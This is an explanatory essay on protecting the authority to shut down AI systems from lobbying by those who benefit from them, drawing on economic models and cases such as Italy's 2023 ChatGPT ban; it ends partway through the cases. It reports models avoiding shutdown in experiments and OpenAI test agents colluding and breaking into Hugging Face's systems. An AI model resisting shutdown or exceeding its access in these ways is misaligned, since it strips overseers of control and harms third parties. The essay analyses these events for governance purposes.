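# Insulating AI shutdown authority from beneficiary pressure

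## Who can switch off an AI system and who wants it kept on

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that proves dangerous or defective may have to stop running, temporarily or permanently. Shutdown authority is the legal or organisational power to order that stop or the system's withdrawal from use. Several parties already hold some of this authority. A developer's management can take its own model offline, a bank can stop using a product it has bought, and a court can grant an injunction. A government can sometimes use a power that lawmakers wrote for another purpose, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026, when an export-control order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models. Few laws address shutdown directly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements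 in only seven.

Whoever has the power to shut down an AI system will hear from its beneficiaries, meaning anyone who would lose if it stopped, such as its developer, investors, business customers, government users or individual users. Beneficiary pressure is the lobbying, litigation, public protest or threats they use to try to prevent, delay or reverse a shutdown. Insulation is any arrangement that reduces the effect of this pressure on the decision. It is meant to make the threat of a shutdown credible, so that those concerned expect the authority to carry it out when the conditions for it are met. Insulation is harder for a more useful system, because more people have good reason to defend it.

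### Four acts that pressure can target

Suppose a network of twelve hospitals relies on one AI model to assign beds and check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. A pharmacist notices that the model sometimes misses one. Four separate steps must follow before the hospitals can safely return to normal, and beneficiaries can apply pressure at each one.

An arrangement that protects only the decision to stop an AI system leaves three other acts exposed to pressure from beneficiaries: detecting the fault, carrying out the stop and reopening the system. The developer may dispute the error rate, or the network may file the pharmacist's reports under user error. A beneficiary who can keep the fault from coming to light never needs to lobby anyone about the decision. If the fault does come to light, the network's chairman may telephone the health minister to influence the decision. After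 a decision to stop, engineers have to cut the model off in twelve hospitals while the network's lawyers ask a court for six more weeks. Someone must later decide whether the system can run again and on what conditions, under pressure to accept the developer's own test of its repair.

Different organisations may perform the four acts, sometimes without knowing of each other. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The law offers little guidance on coordinating these acts. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve,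 or when operation may resume.

### Two neighbouring problems

Beneficiary pressure differs from the technical problem of whether anyone is able to stop the machine, which is often discussed under the same name, "kill switch". The EU's AI Act addresses the technical problem by requiring that high-risk systems have a stop button or a similar procedure. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories had coded under a protocol fixed in advance, and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical in cases involving physical harm or agents (systems that act on their own), and mostly legal or institutional in cases of informational, economic or societal harm. This is evidence that a working button often isn't enough, but the coding does not measure how often beneficiaries talked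 someone out of using a legal power they had.

The other problem is resistance by the AI itself. Researchers working on it try to design agents that shut down when asked, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently, a formulation Thorstad (2026) adopts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The evidence for such resistance is mixed. In the most thorough experiment Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing them to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by spelling out how to shut down. Thorstad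 concludes that such results fall well short of showing that agents would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe.

Beneficiary pressure could keep a system running even if neither problem existed. If every model obeyed every stop command instantly, a person would still have to give the command, and others would still have reasons to talk that person out of it.

### What each class of beneficiary would lose

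A long shutdown of a leading model would sharply cut its developer's revenue while its computing bills continued. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI alone, at roughly $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place. Investors also have similar sums at stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, warns investors that government action could lead to lost revenue and "significant reputational harm".

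Developers also have the most ways to apply pressure. They employ lobbyists, donate to campaigns, know more about the system than the authority does, and can sue. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company sued. It largely won before a district judge in August 2026, lost before a divided appeals panel in September, and then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that can afford to litigate at every level can keep an order in doubt for months, even if it ultimately loses.

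If a model were shut down, business customers would lose the work they have built around it, and they may no longer have the staff who once did that work by hand. OpenAI counted 2.5 million business customers in September 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). These customers have trade associations, and they have contractual claims against the developer. They can also be more sympathetic witnesses than the developer, as when a hospital manager warns of cancelled operations.

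Government users have more influence than their spending suggests. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but a ministry that depends on a model sits inside the same government as the body that might switch it off, and can make its case in private. Governments also differ from one another and change their minds. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. Governments abroad may depend on a model over which they have no say, and Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) describes that reliance as a strategic vulnerability. They can protest diplomatically and, over a longer period, build or buy an alternative.

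Individual users are by far the largest class. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If it were shut down, most would lose some convenience and could move to a rival product within the hour, although a few would lose a livelihood or something they regard as company. Users can vote, complain and protest online. They have little effect on an official's decision when they act alone, but the developer can reach all of them at once through the product.

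### Why small groups press harder

The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A favourable ruling benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member weighs the cost of acting against only his or her own share of the gain. If the whole group would gain V and a member would receive a fraction s of that, the member will act only when sV is greater than the cost c. In a small group somebody's share is usually large enough, but in a large group nobody's may be, even if V is enormous, and everyone waits for someone else to act. Olson argued that a large group can still organise if it can compel its members to contribute or can offer them something that outsiders do not get, as a trade union does with insurance.

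In the hospital case, if the contract is worth $40 million to the developer, a $1 million campaign to keep it makes sense even if the developer pays for all of it. The network's two million patients may have more at stake in total, but no single patient would gain enough from a shutdown to hire a lawyer, and most have never heard of the model. People who would benefit from a shutdown are often in this position, because nobody knows in advance which of them the fault will hurt.

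Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how much the stakes also vary among beneficiaries. Sacra, a research firm, puts revenue from some 11,900 large customers at $26.1 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, or 74% of the total. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The average is roughly $2.2 million for each large customer and $230 for each small one. Spending is only a rough proxy for what a customer would lose in a shutdown, but the gap is nearly ten thousand to one, so the stakes would still be uneven even if the proxy were far off.

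George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) treats regulation as something that industries want and politicians supply in return for votes and money. The state can pay subsidies, fix prices, keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes, and a compact industry will outbid a scattered public for these favours. Regulatory capture in this sense needs no bribery, because the rules the agency follows already serve the industry. A captured regulator with shutdown authority may fail to stop a dangerous system, or it may readily stop a small firm's system at the prompting of a larger rival. A developer's support for strict rules does not prove that it is disinterested, since rules that a large company can afford may keep a smaller one out.

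### What the industry spends on politics

Political spending by AI interests has risen quickly, although the published totals measure different things. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that US lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That sum excludes the lobbying spending that companies reported in their own filings. It includes some work on other subjects and money from groups at odds with the AI companies, such as the record industry's trade association. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that federal lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 reached $2.15 million at Nvidia, which makes AI chips, $2.11 million at Anthropic and $1.53 million at OpenAI, each a company record. In Brussels, the technology industry as a whole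 spends €151 million a year on lobbying, according to two campaign groups cited in taz's *Stark steigende Lobbyausgaben*.

These are small sums for companies of this size. Anthropic's lobbying spending for the quarter would buy about half an hour of the SpaceXAI computing at its full rate. Budgets could grow many times over if a company thought its main product was at risk. After the June withdrawal, federal rules on releasing new models became one of the main issues for AI lobbyists, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

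Election spending is larger and comes from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 US midterm elections. Its rival Public First, which wants stricter rules and has substantial backing from Anthropic, says it spent more than $63 million. Both figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. An independent tracker cited by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, counted a lower total of $79 million across 68 seats. The donors are few, as Olson would have predicted. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest funders.

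The donors got less for their money than they hoped. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Bores lost the primary, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future failed to get the result it wanted in the competitive race where it spent the most, and on the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A large, scattered group can evidently beat a small, rich one when an issue is prominent and people can act on it simply by voting. Shutdown decisions don't meet those conditions. An official may have to decide within days, on technical evidence, while the beneficiaries lobby against a shutdown and the wider public is unaware of the decision.

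A lobby can also be effective without winning elections. NDTV Profit points out that a determined opponent can block or weaken a bill in Congress much more easily than its supporters can pass it. This currently favours beneficiaries, because Congress has not created a general power to halt AI systems. If it did create one, the same obstacles would protect that power from repeal.

### Information about cost, and pressure

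Officials should consider some of what beneficiaries tell them. If a stop would cancel 300 operations a week at the hospital network, the regulator needs to know, because an abrupt shutdown could harm more patients than the fault does. Often only the beneficiaries have that figure. Digital Watch makes the related point that fair procedure gives companies, users and researchers a legitimate interest in knowing when a government can recall a model and what evidence it needs to do so.

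Information of this kind changes the official's estimate of the harm a shutdown would do. Pressure gives that harm more weight in the decision than it should have. When the chairman reminds the minister that an election is near, or the developer hints that it may build its next research centre abroad, the number of operations a shutdown would cancel stays the same, but the minister personally has more to lose by ordering it. The same letter often contains both information and pressure. An inflated estimate is pressure presented as information, and even an accurate one can have too much influence if nobody has estimated the harm of leaving the system on. It helps to ask whether an outsider could check the claim, and whether it would be as persuasive coming from someone with nothing to lose. Insulation that kept out the estimates along with the threats would protect the official but make the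 decision worse.

Three designs are meant to protect shutdown decisions from this pressure. An automatic trigger is a rule set in advance that requires a stop when a stated condition is met, without a new decision. An independent agency with a protected mandate leaves the decision to officials whose legal duties, terms of office, funding and dismissal rules shield them from politicians and industry. A fallback system is another model, an earlier version or a manual procedure that can take over when an AI system stops. It lowers the removal cost, which is what society still loses after the fallbacks have taken over what they can.

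## Why a promise to shut down is hard to keep

An authority may sincerely promise to shut down any AI system that proves dangerous and then fail to do it. The argument for expecting this has four premises. A shutdown causes immediate losses, which fall on organised groups. The harm it prevents is uncertain and spread over many people. The authority therefore gives more weight to the losses than to the harm. Developers foresee that the authority will hesitate, so they take fewer precautions. All four premises are plausible, but they have exceptions, and some of these affect which remedy will work.

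### Losses from a shutdown

The users of a popular AI system are an exception to the claim that the losers are organised. If ChatGPT's scattered users were the only losers, Olson's theory would predict weak resistance. But a shutdown affects all of them on the same day, so they all know what they have lost and who ordered it. The developer can also organise them, and an elected politician may see them as voters even if none of them complains. A large user base probably adds most to the pressure when the developer mobilises it or an election is near.

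Some losses also take time to appear. A hospital that loses its prescription checker notices within the hour, but a company that loses a tool for drafting reports may have weeks before the delays do any harm. The premise is strongest for systems that run continuously and have no ready substitute.

### The harm a shutdown prevents

An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, described the most extreme form of the imbalance. Developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI able to automate the whole economy, but nobody could hold them liable if it escaped control and killed people on a vast scale. The participant concluded that developers hurry and spend too little on safety because they keep the profits while everyone shares the harms. This is one expert's reasoning, not a finding of the study. The same expert pointed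 out that other developers' recklessness endangers each developer's own employees, so even the beneficiaries have something to gain from a credible shutdown threat if it also applies to their rivals.

Some harm is certain and concentrated. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was a single company with its own security team. Such a victim can push for a shutdown as hard as a developer resists it.

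Uncertainty can also lead an official to underreact or overreact to a risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for advanced AI, reviews psychological research on rare disasters. People tend either to treat a very small probability as zero or to give it far too much weight, and they overestimate the chance of events that come vividly to mind. Company managers show these biases too, and there is little reason to think officials don't. An official may ignore a 1% risk for years, then exaggerate it the week after a widely reported accident.

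### How the authority weighs them

An official who orders a shutdown is responsible for losses that everyone can see. If the decision was right, the harm it was meant to prevent never happens, and nobody can prove that it would have. If the official leaves the system on, there may be no harm, or it may come after the official has left the job. This gives officials a reason to wait even when nobody lobbies them. The reason is weaker if an inquiry could later trace a catastrophe to one person's failure to act.

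Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued its export-control order only three days after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method of bypassing the model's safeguards was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capabilities. An authority can evidently give beneficiaries' losses too little weight as well as too much. But the order was easier to issue because customers had had only three days to build anything around the public model, so the case is weak evidence of what a government would do to a system that hospitals had relied on for three years.

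### A model of the decision

A small model with invented numbers shows how these forces combine. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. Let p be the chance that a system causes serious harm if it stays on, H the size of that harm, and S the removal cost. Leaving the system on then costs pH on average. If a shutdown would remove the danger completely, stopping is right when

pH > S.

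Suppose p is 10%, H is $200 million and S is $12 million. The expected harm is $20 million, which is more than S, so the authority should stop the system.

Now let λ (lambda) be the extra weight that beneficiary pressure gives to the removal cost in the authority's decision. An authority with λ = 0 counts the cost at its true size, and an authority with λ = 1 counts it twice. A pressured authority stops the system only if

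pH > (1+λ)S.

With λ = 1, the right-hand side is 24, which is more than 20, so the authority leaves the system on when it should stop it. This is forbearance, a regulator's choice not to act even though the conditions for acting are met. Pressure changes the outcome only when p is between 6% and 12%. Above 12%, the authority would still stop the system, and below 6%, it would be right to leave it on.

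Each of the three designs changes a different part of this calculation. Insulation that cuts λ to 0.5 lowers the right-hand side to 18, so the authority stops the system. In general, the authority stops the system whenever λ is below pH/S − 1, which is about 0.67 here. A fallback that halves S lowers the right-hand side to 12, so the authority stops the system even though λ is still 1.

An automatic trigger set at p = 6%, the level at which pH equals the original S, fires because p is 10%. But it may be possible to override the trigger, and the pressured authority would want to, because it counts the shutdown as a loss of 24 and the harm avoided as only 20. The trigger survives only if overriding it would cause the authority a loss greater than the difference of 4. That loss might be time in the legislature, a defeat in court, or voters' anger at a broken promise.

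Nobody can measure p or H this precisely for a leading model, and beneficiaries will dispute both. If the developer persuaded the authority that p was only 5%, the expected harm would appear to be 10, and stopping would look wrong even to an official under no pressure. Protecting the official from lobbying would not correct that error.

### Why good intentions are not enough

The problems so far have come from λ, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a promise can fail even without pressure or selfishness. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses exist, dams and levees to protect them are worth their cost. Builders know this, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams and levees. If the government could bind itself never to protect the houses, nobody would build them.

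Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best in advance is no longer best when it has to be carried out. In the two-period version of the argument, people make decisions in the first period based on what they expect the government to do in the second. A government that waits and then chooses the best available policy ignores how expectations of that choice affected the earlier decisions. Its policy is the best overall only if expectations did not change those decisions, or if the changes made no difference to society. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when the government considers the entire future correctly, because nothing makes a later government take account of how people acted earlier because they expected it to give way. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that, surprisingly, the problem arises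 even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists bank regulation and taxation as other fields where it matters.

Releasing an AI model into hospitals can be like building on the flood plain. If the hospitals come to depend on it so heavily that S reaches 25, an authority with λ = 0 will leave it on, and will be right to, because the expected harm is still only 20. A developer that foresees this has a reason to spread its product quickly and deal with faults later. Insulation alone cannot solve this problem, since the authority is already weighing the costs correctly. The remedy has to come before hospitals depend on the model. It could be a limit on how fast a system spreads, or a requirement that a fallback exist before anyone relies on it.

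### Whether developers take fewer precautions

A credible threat of shutdown may do most of its good without being carried out. Suppose the developer could spend 3 on precautions that cut p from 10% to 4%, and would lose 10 if the authority shut its system down. If it expects a shutdown, it will spend the 3. Society then bears the 3 and an expected harm of 8, a total of 11, compared with 12 for shutting the system down and 20 for leaving the unsafe version on. If the developer expects the authority to leave the system on, and would not have to pay for the harm, it has no reason to spend anything. The threat need not be certain, since with these numbers the developer gains from taking precautions once it thinks a shutdown is more than 30% likely without them.

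Governments have the same difficulty with disasters generally. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that they cannot credibly refuse to rescue a critical industry or help the victims of a major disaster, and that they often fail to charge for this implicit guarantee. People who expect help then have less reason to be careful, a problem the insurance literature calls charity hazard. The paper cites evidence that the US government's backstop for terrorism insurance made insurers less careful than comparable programmes in other rich countries did. The US flood insurance programme has struggled to charge prices that match the risk, but studies suggest that quirks of human psychology have largely prevented the carelessness this should encourage.

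A company may also take care because it wants to survive. The same paper describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its current assets. The company may take even more care than one with unlimited funds if an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, but it takes too little if running out of money is the bigger danger. The threat of a shutdown might work similarly. A profitable developer could be cautious to protect its future income even if the threat were doubtful, while one short of cash might gamble on a risky release.

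Safety rules can lower precautions as well as raise them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general system and another that adapts it to a particular use. If the regulator sets a low minimum standard for the second company only, the first may spend less on safety, and the finished product may be less safe than with no rule. But well-chosen standards for both can make the product safer and leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. They would then be willing to pay for regulation. Perez reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinating checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, which is consistent with the model. The proposal concerned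 the pace of development and did not settle who could stop a system already in use.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also finds that companies invest less in safety than would be best for their industry as a whole, and that higher fines for accidents can encourage them to invest more. Its analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement, which is in doubt when a shutdown is costly. The premise that developers expect forbearance and take fewer precautions is therefore reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown and probably varies with a developer's finances and how much of the harm it would have to pay for.

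### An official with different priorities

Kydland and Prescott's best-known example concerns inflation. A government can reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. People learn to expect this, so the economy ends up with higher inflation and no more jobs than before. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a person is less tempted to let prices rise, and the public knows it. But this banker will do too little to protect employment when a large shock hits the economy, so Rogoff's ideal candidate gives inflation a weight that is large but finite.

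For shutdowns, the equivalent is an official who cares more about harm than the public does. If the official counts the expected harm pH double, this cancels λ = 1, and the official makes the right decision on the hospital system. But suppose the same official considers a little-known system with the same removal cost of 12, an expected harm of 7 and no lobby to defend it. The official counts the harm as 14 and shuts the system down, although it should stay on. A severe official may correct the bias in favour of powerful developers but treat weak ones unfairly.

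*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* offers a different solution to Rogoff's problem. The government gives the central bank an inflation target somewhat below the rate it really wants, to offset the expected bias, instead of looking for an unusually strict banker. This achieves the right average inflation without making employment more variable, provided that unemployment in one period does not carry over into the next. A shutdown law could likewise put the correction into the agency's mandate rather than rely on the appointee's temperament. Outsiders can read a mandate, and it remains in force when the appointee leaves. But lawmakers would have to know roughly how large the bias is, which is difficult because pressure varies much more between AI systems than the temptation to inflate does from year to year.

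### Money already spent

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that companies in socialist economies could lose money year after year because they knew the state would cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. People usually explain it by politics, such as fear of unemployment, but *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that ordinary profit-seeking can have the same result.

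In their model, a bank cannot tell good projects from poor ones when it first lends. A good project finishes after one stage. A poor one needs a second loan of the same size. Suppose each loan is 1 and a finished poor project returns 1.3. The bank would never have lent 2 to get back 1.3. But after the first stage, it has already spent the first 1. It would lose all of that by stopping, but only 0.7 in total by lending another 1, so it lends. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and apply for loans they would not have wanted if they had expected the bank to stop.

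Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money between two banks. The second bank cannot see how well the first has supervised the project, and it demands a share of the returns. The first bank then gains less from careful supervision and does less of it. If this brings the expected return from finishing the project below 1, neither bank will continue, the threat to stop becomes credible, and the entrepreneur never applies. The arrangement also discourages projects that are slow but would eventually be very profitable.

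A ministry that has spent $50 million fitting an AI system into its offices is in the first bank's position. Each further year looks cheap compared with starting again, so the ministry is a poor choice to decide whether the system should stop. A separate authority has no such investment to defend, though it may be too quick to abandon a useful system with early faults. Dewatripont and Maskin add that threatening poor entrepreneurs with prison may not work if the bank needs them to finish the project. An authority that needs the developer's engineers to repair a model faces the same difficulty.

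### When both sides want to cancel the punishment

Even an authority that has ordered a shutdown may bargain it away. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied two players who interact repeatedly and can talk after one of them cheats. In one of their examples, each player earns 2 a round if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other earns 3. Each could try to deter cheating by threatening never to cooperate again. But once someone has cheated, both would give up 2 a round by carrying out the threat, so they have good reason to forgive and resume cooperating. If they expect to forgive, the threat won't deter cheating.

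A better punishment makes the cheater cooperate for several rounds while the victim does not. The cheater loses 1 a round and the victim earns 3, which is more than the victim would get from normal cooperation, so the victim has no reason to stop early. Farrell and Maskin call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point at which both would prefer to switch to another part of the same agreement. Broadly, the punished player must do worse than under cooperation even when responding to the punishment as well as possible, and the punisher must do at least as well as under cooperation. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* contains the same insight about this game, and disproved Farrell's earlier conjecture that no cooperation would survive renegotiation. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*,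 later found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's 1989 proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

A shutdown is usually a punishment that hurts everyone. The developer loses revenue, the public loses a service, and both may welcome a deal in which the developer promises a repair and the system stays on. Other developers will notice such a deal, which weakens the threat of shutdown. The threat would be more credible if a shutdown did not hurt the people the authority answers to, for example because the developer had to pay for the fallback and refund its customers. Such payments shift more of the loss onto the developer without reducing society's total loss, and the developer may then fight the order harder. The theory behind this argument also assumes patient players who meet repeatedly, whereas an authority might shut down a major model only once in a decade.

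### Dependence makes the promise weaker

People rely more on a useful system over time, as they redesign their work around it and lose the skills to manage without it. Suppose this raises S from 12 to 16 in the model. Stopping is still right, because the expected harm is 20. But with λ = 1, the authority counts the loss from removal as 32. This exceeds the expected harm by 12, up from 4 before, although S has risen by only a third.

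| Remedy | Removal cost S = 12 | Removal cost S = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 < 24, stays on | 20 < 32, stays on |
| Insulation cuts λ to 0.5 | 20 > 18, stops | 20 < 24, stays on |
| Fallback halves S | 20 > 12, stops | 20 > 16, stops |
| Trigger at p = 6% | Stops if repeal costs more than 4 | Stops if repeal costs more than 12 |

The original insulation is no longer sufficient, and the authority would act only if λ fell below 0.25. The fallback still works, but only if it keeps up with the system and continues to take over half of what society would lose, which it may not do if nobody has updated it or practised using it.

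*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies a similar problem in international politics: how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is "tying hands", which means increasing the future penalty for breaking the promise, for instance by making the promise publicly so that the country's reputation depends on keeping it. But if AI greatly increases what a country could gain by breaking its word, today's penalty may become too small to deter it. The people in power, or their aims, may also change. A shutdown trigger has both weaknesses. If the authority loses 6 by repealing the trigger, the trigger is safe while S is 12 but unsafe once S is 16, and the official who has to enforce it may not be the one who promised to.

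People would still need to show restraint even if an AI were built to shut itself down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing ordinary work. The AI's designers would put it in a deliberately weak enclosure with an off switch just outside. An AI that was not very capable could not reach the switch and would do its work, while one with dangerous abilities would break out and switch itself off. Conitzer worries that such an AI might fail to escape for a long time, while people became extremely dependent on it, perhaps for their survival, and then one day escape and shut down. Going back to an earlier model might help if the damage was not too sudden. But if a published discovery had shown the AI how to escape, earlier models might use it too.

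Conitzer also points out that the shutdown mechanism would be pointless if people immediately switched the AI back on in a stronger enclosure. The paper's informal proof that dangerous AI would never be built therefore has to assume that people stop creating stronger systems once one has shut itself down. This is the same kind of promise a shutdown authority makes, and the lost benefits would tempt people to break it.

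### The case for leaving room for judgement

All this seems to favour fixing the decision in advance and allowing no exceptions. The main argument against a fixed rule is that the authority will know more later. The trigger at p = 6% was right when S was 12, but with S at 16, stopping is right only if p is above 8%. If p is 7%, the expected harm is 14, less than S, and the trigger will shut down a system that should stay on. An official who could set the rule aside could avoid this mistake, but could also set it aside at 10%, when the shutdown is right.

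*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyses this trade-off for a person saving for retirement, who knows they will be tempted to spend too much but may also have good reasons to spend that nobody can foresee. It would be best to leave every option open if there were no temptation, and to fix the whole plan in advance if there were no new information. When both are present, the best plan always takes away some freedom at the extreme. Under certain conditions on how much the person's needs can vary, the best plan is to require them to save at least a set amount and let them decide freely above it. This is because someone who wants to spend more than the limit allows would be overspending even if their need were the greatest possible. The person should have less freedom when temptation is stronger and more when their genuine needs vary more widely. The paper suggests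 that the same reasoning could justify caps on government spending.

A shutdown law could have a similar minimum. Suppose lawmakers know only that the removal cost will be between 12 and 16. They could require a stop whenever p is above 8%, which is right for every removal cost in that range, and leave lower values of p to the authority's judgement. However, a pressured authority with λ = 1 would still fail to stop the system when p was between 6% and 8%, even if S was only 12 and it should stop it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether those missed shutdowns matter more than the wrongful ones that a trigger at 6% could cause.

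The saver's dilemma exists only because nobody else can verify the reasons for spending. If an outsider could, Amador and colleagues note, a contract could allow for those reasons in advance. Likewise, if someone independent of both the developer and the authority could measure the harm from removing an AI system, the law could base the trigger on that measurement, and the authority would need much less discretion. A hospital's cancelled operations are fairly easy to count, but the loss to a billion people who use a chatbot for different purposes is harder to measure, so a fixed rule for the chatbot is more likely to be wrong.

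## Four attempts to stop an AI product or company, and how they ended

The arguments so far suggest that an authority will often give way to beneficiaries. A restart does not prove that it did, because a repaired system should run again. One way to tell is to check whether anyone fixed the stated fault before the restart. For example, US aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and Perez recounts that each aircraft could fly again only after its operator had made the corrections the regulators specified. The same test can be applied to four attempts to stop an AI product or company, although one of them removed a chief executive and left the AI running.

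### ChatGPT in Italy, March to April 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used ordinary privacy law to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no clear legal basis for training on it. According to Security Affairs, the Garante also tested OpenAI's chatbot, found that its answers were not always accurate, and complained that it gave children unsuitable answers. OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost at once. The Decoder (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government.

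The pressure was fairly mild. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, publicly called the order disproportionate. OpenAI's executives met the Garante on 5 April, and over the next two days the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the restriction, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante instead published a list of measures and promised to suspend the restriction if OpenAI adopted them by 30 April.

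ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. By then OpenAI had published a page telling users and non-users which personal data it used for training, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted. It had also given Europeans a form for keeping their chats out of training. OpenAI had yet to meet two demands, for an age-verification system and a public information campaign, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people and offered to delete them instead.

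The repair was real but incomplete. The Garante accepted promises on some points and left the legality of the training to an investigation that continued after the restart. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training without an adequate legal basis. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction. The court therefore never ruled on the most serious complaint.

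The Garante probably also had an easier task than a regulator would have now, because ChatGPT was four months old and few Italian organisations had built their work around it.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. The board governed a non-profit that controlled the company selling ChatGPT. Its duty was to the non-profit's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and investors could not vote the directors out, so on paper it was unusually well protected. The dismissal did not stop any AI system, but a board that could dismiss the chief executive could also have withdrawn a product.

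The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. Employees and investors therefore had to weigh a definite loss against an accusation they could not assess. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also stood to lose money because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was now in doubt. Late on 21 November the company announced an agreement for Altman to return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

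Nobody had investigated or remedied the alleged lack of candour by the time Altman returned. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated it and reported to a new board in March 2024. It found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal. The old board may have been wrong, but pressure still reversed its decision, because the review that might have justified Altman's return came more than three months after it.

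The directors' legal protection secured their seats but could not stop employees from leaving. In the earlier model, the employees' threat to leave raised both the removal cost S and the weight λ that the board gave to S. Even directors indifferent to criticism would have had to consider what they would be governing if nearly everyone left.

### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

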